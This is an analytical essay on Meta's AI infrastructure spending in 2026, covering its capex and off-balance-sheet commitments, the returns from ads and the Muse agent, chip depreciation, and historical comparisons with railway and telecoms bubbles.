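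Zuckerberg gave the range off the cuff, as Witman noted. Meta's capex forecast of $115 billion to $135 billion, published a few weeks later, falls within it, so he may have been remembering the 2026 budget. The headline of Dina (2026), *Zuckerberg admits Meta spent $200B on AI without knowing it would work*, uses the top of that rough range and describes a commitment as money already spent.

Wang answered that it was not clear at all that the plan would work, according to Dina's account, which relies on Bloomberg's. 凤凰网's *扎克伯格承认AI豪赌没底* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg report, adds that Wang could offer a gut judgement about where the team was heading but no guarantee. In both accounts, Meta committed the money without any assurance from the person in charge of the models.

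Ordering data centres before seeing the model is less reckless than it sounds, because they take longer to build than models take to train. A company that waits to see the model first will always get its data centre late.

Susan Li's warning is harder to fit into Zuckerberg's argument. According to Wang, she said that "this model has to work" and that if it was good, "it's all good". If spare compute were as useful to advertising and outside customers as Zuckerberg had told investors weeks earlier, a disappointing model would have been only a setback.

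Li may have been pressuring Wang rather than giving him a forecast. Wang was also telling the story ten months later, in a bar-room setting, after the model had turned out well. Still, Meta's accounts partly support her warning. By the third quarter of 2026, cash flow was negative even though advertising was growing quickly and the lab had produced a good model. If the model had failed, Meta would have had the same data centres to pay for and a much weaker case to make to the people buying its stock.

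Meta would therefore survive being wrong, but it is less certain that it could keep building, especially if something else goes wrong at the same time. Gerut (2026) reported in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* that on the day of the October results, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in penalties over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal. Meta plans to appeal, but the penalties equal 30% of its cash and securities.

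### What capex leaves out

Capex covers the property and equipment Meta buys and the principal it repays on finance leases, which work much like purchases on credit. It omits ordinary rent, cloud services and most of what Meta has promised to pay later. Under American accounting rules, a lease goes onto the balance sheet when the tenant can start using the property, so a lease on a half-built data centre does not appear yet.

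In October 2025, for example, Meta moved Hyperion, its huge data-centre site in Louisiana, into a joint venture owned 80% by funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and 20% by Meta. The venture builds the site and Meta rents it, which keeps the construction debt off Meta's books. The first lease runs for only four years, so in principle Meta can leave if it has overbuilt. But Meta still bears some of the risk, because it guaranteed the investors that it would make up part of the difference if it leaves and the buildings have lost too much value.

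Dina cites a study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that puts Meta's off-balance-sheet debt at about $420 billion, of which only $27 billion is for Hyperion, the Louisiana site. A week after Dina's article, Meta reported a broader figure in its quarterly filing, about $825 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for data centres, AI infrastructure and cloud computing, according to BNN Bloomberg. That is four times Meta's 2025 revenue.

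Adding the two figures would probably count some contracts twice. The $825 billion shows how far Meta has already committed itself, but it is not the amount at risk, because Meta gets buildings and computing in return and will pay over several years. A binding contract to buy has none of the "option value" that Li described in 2025, because Meta must pay whether superintelligence comes in 2028 or 2038.

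The $200 billion that Zuckerberg was willing to misspend would buy about 3.3 to 4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, based on his estimate of $50 billion to $60 billion for a one-gigawatt site. Meta is building four "superclusters" of more than a gigawatt each, according to Almazora, and expects to nearly double its total capacity in 2026. The $200 billion is therefore close to the full price of those four sites.

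### What the money has brought in

So far the return has come almost entirely from advertising. Meta's ad revenue grew 22% in 2025, 27% in the second quarter of 2026 and 26% in the third, when it reached $63.1 billion. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reported that the number of ads shown rose 10% in the third quarter and the average price per ad rose 14%.

AI plausibly contributes to both. Better recommendations keep people scrolling, which makes room for more ads, and better targeting makes each ad worth more to the advertiser. Daily users grew only 3%, so most of the growth came from showing each person more ads and charging more for them. But the results do not separate AI's effect from other possible causes, such as Meta putting more ads on each screen or advertisers having more to spend, which raises prices.

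If ad revenue would have kept growing at its 2025 rate of 22% without the new spending, and AI caused all of the acceleration since then, the extra four percentage points of growth are worth roughly $2 billion a quarter, or $8 billion a year. Capex over the past four quarters was $108 billion. The estimate of AI's contribution could be too low, since AI already accounted for some of the growth in 2025, but it could as easily be too high. Advertising gains on this scale would take a long time to pay for the build-out, though much of the new capacity has only just come into use or is still under construction.

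Meta has also begun to use its new models in its older business. Li said in October that the Muse models were taking over the analysis of posts and ads. In offline tests they did better than the systems they replaced and cost over 80% less per item. Meta has not said whether the saving has carried over to live use.

The more visible product is Muse, a personal agent that shops, books appointments and runs other errands. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026, and it soon became the most popular free app on Apple's App Store. Within about six weeks, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, and around a quarter of them, or about 2.5 million, used it on a given day. That is an impressive start for a new app, but it is less than 0.1% of the 3.6 billion people who use Meta's services every day.

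Meta has reported no revenue from Muse. It has mentioned transaction fees, subscriptions and business services as possible sources, and Li expects its AI businesses to start adding revenue in 2027. To earn a 10% return on $200 billion, Meta would need $20 billion of profit a year. That is $2,000 a year from each of Muse's first 10 million users, or $20 from each of a billion users. Making $20 per user is conceivable, since Meta already makes far more than that from ads, but Muse would need about a hundred times as many users.

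Some of Muse's revenue may also come at the expense of Meta's advertising revenue. Wallace (2026) points out in *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* that shopping agents could disrupt the advertising business that pays for them. Someone who asks an agent to find running shoes may see none of the ads they would see while browsing Instagram. Meta could charge sellers for a place in the agent's recommendations, but users would then have reason to wonder whose interests the agent was serving.

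On 12 October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model from its new lab that it calls frontier-class. Its executives said the model could match OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude at programming and at financial and legal questions. Meta made two versions and, VentureBeat reported, offers outside developers only the weaker one through its programming interface. Even so, Muse Wonder is a real recovery from Llama 4 and the main result Meta can show since Zuckerberg spoke to Alex Heath in 2025.

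### Selling compute

Meta could also earn money by selling compute, which Zuckerberg had told investors that outsiders wanted to buy. A sceptic might see this as an admission that Meta is building more than it needs, while a supporter might see it as a hedge, since a company that can rent out a data centre loses less by building it early.

Meta's purchases of cloud computing are some evidence against the first reading, at least for now. In January it listed spending on other companies' clouds among the infrastructure costs that would drive most of its expense growth in 2026, and cloud computing is part of the $825 billion it has committed. A company with idle data centres would not normally rent more, unless it had signed the contracts before it knew it would have spare capacity. The evidence could change in 2027, once the doubled capacity is running. If Meta then leases out computing capacity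 on short contracts at good prices, it will have a working hedge, but long contracts at prices that don't cover the cost of the chips would suggest that it had built too much.

### How investors have reacted

Shortly before the October results, Witman wrote that investors had flinched at each increase in the capex forecast. The July increase came with a 91% fall in free cash flow. In October capex was higher still and free cash flow was negative, yet Meta's shares rose more than 5% in after-hours trading. Gerut attributed the rise to revenue growth and the early popularity of the new AI tools, and Euronews' *Meta shares jump 5% as AI investments fuel revenue growth* (2026) gives a similar explanation in its headline.

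The enthusiasm seems to have been brief. By the next day BNN Bloomberg had published a story headlined "Steep bill for AI buildout punishes Meta, other tech favourites". The share sale followed on the Monday, and analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, expected investors to keep asking how Meta would pay for its plans and whether it would need to raise more money.

Shareholders can do little except sell, because Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with extra votes. The new class of stock that the company plans to sell in 2027 carries no votes. Whether or not his bet is right, he can keep building through a long period of disapproval, which a chief executive with an ordinary stake could not do.

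### What would count as misspent

Zuckerberg never defined misspending, so anyone judging Meta's spending by his remark has to choose a test. The most literal test is idle capacity. Meta reports its capital expenditure and total costs but not how much of its computing capacity is in use, so an outsider would have to infer idleness from cancelled leases, delayed sites or compute sold cheaply.

Write-downs are easier to observe. When a company no longer expects a group of assets to earn back their recorded value, it has to reduce that value and report the loss. Meta wrote down some of its offices by $383 million in 2024, and its accounts for 2025 and the first half of 2026 list no similar charge. But write-downs come late and can leave out a good deal of waste. If Meta moved surplus chips from AI research to ad ranking, where they earned a little, it might never have to write them down.

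The most demanding test is whether the investment earns more than its cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at similar risk. Meta's accounts allow only a crude estimate for the whole company. Without the two legal charges, operating income in the first nine months of 2026 was $8.4 billion higher than a year earlier, or about $11 billion at an annual rate. Between the end of 2024 and June 2026, Meta's property and equipment grew by $104 billion. If the new assets had produced all of the extra income, they would be earning about 11% before tax, which is respectable. But some of the increase surely came from growth in the ad business that would have happened anyway, and much of the new assets' depreciation is still to come. On the other hand, some of the sites are unfinished and have earned nothing yet. Outsiders will be able to make a better estimate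 only if Meta reports what Muse and any sales of compute bring in separately from advertising, and Li expects 2027 to be the first year with much to report.

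## Whether the AI build-out is a bubble

In the Access interview, Zuckerberg pointed to past bubbles in railways and fibre-optic networks. The people who built them were chasing something very valuable, he said, and in most cases it proved worth even more than they had expected. But they took on too much debt, and when they hit "some blip", such as a recession or a couple of years of weak demand, many went out of business. Their assets then sold cheaply, which Sources quotes him as calling a "great opportunity to go buy more". The German technology site heise's *Mark Zuckerberg considers "bursting of the AI bubble" possible* notes that this mostly helps large companies, which can afford to buy the assets.

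Zuckerberg acknowledged that AI might be an exception. If models keep getting more capable every year and demand keeps growing, there may be no collapse. But demand would also have to grow as fast as borrowers assumed when they took out their loans. A company that borrowed expecting its sales to double can fail even if they rise by 30%.

Debt has grown quickly since he spoke. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) already described a shift from cash flow to borrowing. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites projections that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will together spend more on capex in 2026 than their operations bring in, for the first time. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI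 deals could deepen a market correction* (Stan, 2026).

Some projects are far more heavily leveraged than the companies behind them. Meta's Hyperion venture owes about 90% of what its assets are worth, so a 10% fall in their value would wipe out the owners' stake. Banks hold about half of the debt in structures like this, according to 许's *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese report on Van Nieuwerburgh's research.

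### Railways and fibre

American railway companies laid 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871, much of it in remote areas. By November 1873 a financial panic had bankrupted 55 of them, and another 60 failed over the following year. Yet the national network grew from about 53,000 miles in 1870 to nearly 200,000 in 1900. The railways' promoters correctly saw that the country needed more track, but they expected it to become profitable sooner than it did.

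The telecoms boom followed a similar course. American telecoms companies raised their annual investment from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000. When the sector crashed in 2002, customers were using only 2.7% of the fibre. Lazarus reported that dot-com shares lost more than $5 trillion. Much of the fibre later carried streaming video and cloud computing, often for companies that had bought it cheaply.

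AI investment is on course to be larger relative to the economy than the railway or internet and fibre booms were. Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of American AI investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year. He estimates that railway investment averaged 2.2% a year between 1870 and 1890, and that internet and fibre investment averaged 1.1% during its boom. The AI figure is a forecast, however, and was 2.8% in an earlier draft, from March 2026. Actual spending on data centres and their equipment has reached about 2.5% of GDP, already more than the railway average.

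William Gildea studied about 200 technology booms that needed a physical build-out and found that three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) notes that AI shares two features with the busts: investors can buy shares in companies that do nothing but AI, and outsiders are paying for much of the construction, often with debt. This count probably exaggerates the danger somewhat, because historians notice a boom more easily when it ends in a crash. But even if the true rate were one in two, it would support Zuckerberg's view that a bubble is "quite possible".

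The historian Liaquat Ahamed, who has written a book about the crash of 1873, is more worried. He wrote in Fortune that the AI build-out left him "genuinely frightened" (Ahamed, 2026).

### How long the chips last

Railway track and fibre could still be used if demand took a decade to arrive, but AI chips would be obsolete by then. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, by Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, and goes out of date much faster than the building.

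How fast servers lose their value is disputed. In January 2025 Meta began depreciating most of its servers over a longer period, 5.5 years, which it expected to cut that year's depreciation by about $2.9 billion. Michael Burry, the investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, objected to such changes in November 2025. He argued that Nvidia releases new chips every two or three years, so companies buying them should be shortening their estimates of how long the equipment will last. By his calculation, the big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and Meta would be overstating its profit by about 21% by 2028.

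Nvidia replied, in a memo to analysts, that its customers depreciate its chips over four to six years because the chips last that long, and that chips it released in 2020 were still running at high utilisation. Amazon, however, had cut the assumed useful life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster.

Burry infers a chip's useful life too readily from the product cycle, since a better chip on the market doesn't make an old one worthless. But Nvidia's evidence comes from a time of scarcity, when almost any working chip could earn money. In a glut, owners would switch off the oldest chips first, because they do less work for the same electricity. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on whether there is a bubble.

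The equipment's lifespan matters to Zuckerberg's argument because it changes the cost of building too early. Suppose Meta spends $200 billion, two-thirds of it on equipment and the rest on buildings and power that last 25 years, and everything stands idle for two years. Meta loses about $54 billion if the equipment lasts 5.5 years, and about $94 billion if it lasts three. If being late would cost $1,000 billion and the extra capacity would certainly prevent that loss, the shorter lifespan raises the break-even probability of early superintelligence only from about 5% to 9%. Burry's objection is more damaging to Meta's reported profits than to the case for building early, unless the capacity stays idle for much longer than two years.

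In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton points out that investors lost money in the railway, electricity and telecoms busts, but society kept useful infrastructure. He doubts that generative AI will leave the same legacy. The chips are a good reason for doubt, although the power connections and buildings would survive.

### Buying after a crash

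Zuckerberg's account of bubbles is in tension with his advice to build fast. If builders often fail and others buy their assets cheaply, it is better to wait and buy, and his concession that a crash is quite possible strengthens the case for waiting. The telecoms crash shows how large the discount can be. Global Crossing, a fibre company, listed about $22 billion of assets when it filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and a Singaporean company then bought a 61.5% stake for $250 million.

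The case for waiting fails if superintelligence arrives before the crash. Suppose Meta thinks a crash within two years is 50% likely, and that it could then buy $200 billion worth of capacity for $100 billion. Waiting would save $50 billion on average. If being late would cost $1,000 billion, Meta should wait only if it puts the chance of superintelligence arriving first below 5%. If being late would cost $200 billion, the threshold rises to 25%.

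The short life of chips makes waiting less attractive. Meta estimates that a three-year-old server has only 45% of its life left, so buying one at half price saves nothing per year of use. If waiting saved money only on buildings, sites and power, which make up a third of the cost, it would save about $17 billion and the threshold would fall below 2%. Both figures are probably too low, because chipmakers would also cut the price of new chips in a crash.

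Meta would also need cash to buy after a crash, and the more it builds beforehand, the less cash it will have. Zuckerberg would presumably answer that Meta's advertising profits let it do some of both, but companies that had held back would get the largest discounts.

### What people mean by a bubble

Someone who calls AI a bubble may mean that AI shares are overpriced, that companies are building too much capacity, or that the technology is worth less than its promoters think. In August 2025 Sam Altman agreed that there was overpricing but rejected the idea that the technology was overrated. "When bubbles happen, smart people get overexcited about a kernel of truth," he told The Verge. Lazarus reported that he thought investors were overvaluing some start-ups, but he considered AI itself the kernel of truth. He also said at the time that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres,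 so he evidently wasn't worried about building too many. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, also spoke of a bubble but expected AI to create economic value as the internet had, according to heise.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, denied that there was a bubble in November 2025, telling investors that Nvidia saw "something very different". He was talking about chip orders, which bear on the question of capacity, and he had an obvious interest in the answer. The investment firm PIMCO calls the comparison with 1990s telecoms "useful, but incomplete" and thinks investors no longer fund the build-out "on faith alone". PIMCO also has an interest, because it bought a large part of Hyperion's debt. Van Nieuwerburgh has not called AI a bubble and is more concerned that nobody can see who would bear the losses if it were one.

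### Share prices

The strongest evidence that AI shares were overpriced came in the autumn of 2026. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, losing more than $2.5 trillion in value, and the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). But Nvidia also faced a scandal around Huang and a reported investigation into its accounting, among other problems, so its fall is a poor measure of what investors think of AI in general.

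Nvidia also raised its forecast for 2027 revenue that month, citing runaway demand for its chips. Its shares lost almost half their value while its customers were ordering more, and a fall of that kind doesn't help a company hoping to buy data centres cheaply.

Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026) reported that AI shares had recovered part of the loss by 1 December. Three days later the Nasdaq fell 2.4% after a report that Nvidia was delaying a financial filing. Investors were also worried about OpenAI's revenue targets, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

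A deeper fall would hurt the American economy, though perhaps less than the scale of the boom suggests. The economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because about three-quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to American output. The figure was 0.6% with the stock market boom included. If both reversed, he estimated, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, with "nothing resembling a recession". Furman cautions in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that this is only one model.

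The International Monetary Fund fears a worse outcome because of how AI companies finance one another. In 14 deals it reviewed, investors led by hyperscalers put about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt into AI companies in return for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*). For example, a cloud company might buy a stake in an AI lab that agrees to rent its data centres. If the lab's customers don't turn up, the cloud company loses both its investment and its rental income, which the IMF calls "wrong-way risk". Stan reported that a handful of companies hold most of the financing and the revenue promises, so one failure could affect several investors at once.

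### Capacity and demand

There was no general surplus of AI capacity in late 2026. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Past busts came after companies had built ahead of paying customers, and by this measure AI companies had not yet done so. Memory chips were also scarce. Fed economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI demand had raised memory chip prices. In December the market research firm IDC reported that supply agreements and AI orders had taken up about half of available memory capacity.

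However, the scarcity of parts mainly reflects builders' high expectations. Gerut reported that analysts put the industry's capex at $790 billion in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025, and forecast $1.2 trillion for 2027. Warren and Gildea calculate that to cover the data centres companies have committed to for the next two years, revenue must grow 64% a year, to about 2.7 times its present level.

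OpenAI's figures give some support to both sides. The Next Web reported that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Growth then seems to have stalled. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Flat revenue is a bad sign when the build-out needs growth of 64% a year, though two months are too short a period to establish a trend.

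The losses also make the 143% less reassuring. In the third quarter, OpenAI's revenue covered less than half of its costs, and investors had to supply the rest. If Warren and Gildea's revenue figure includes what OpenAI pays for computing, investors are funding some of the demand for data centres, and that demand could disappear if they lose confidence.

Falling prices are harder to interpret. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. If customers kept buying the same level of ability as its price fell at that rate, their use would have to grow about 21-fold a year to produce 64% more revenue. In practice, many switch to better, more expensive models. Cheaper computing also opens up new uses, and Van Nieuwerburgh quotes a data-centre developer who said the queue of new uses was 12 miles long.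 Nobody yet knows whether the customers for those uses will pay enough.

### The value of the technology

Few people in the bubble debate think AI is useless, but there is still little evidence that it has made the whole economy more productive. Carollo and colleagues found that most American companies were using AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on national productivity was small. Most of their analysis dates from June 2026, but Furman, writing in November, also thought the signs of higher productivity were "debatable and not large".

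Zuckerberg's comparison with railways requires only that AI eventually prove valuable, and he is very likely right about that. The return on his $200 billion depends on whether customers will want the capacity before the chips go out of date, which is harder to predict. If superintelligence arrived by 2028, there would probably be no surplus capacity, even if AI shares had crashed in the meantime. If it arrived ten years later, Meta would have to find other uses for the chips it bought in 2026 or write them off. The industry can still limit the damage because, as Warren and Gildea point out, companies can cut orders for undelivered chips.
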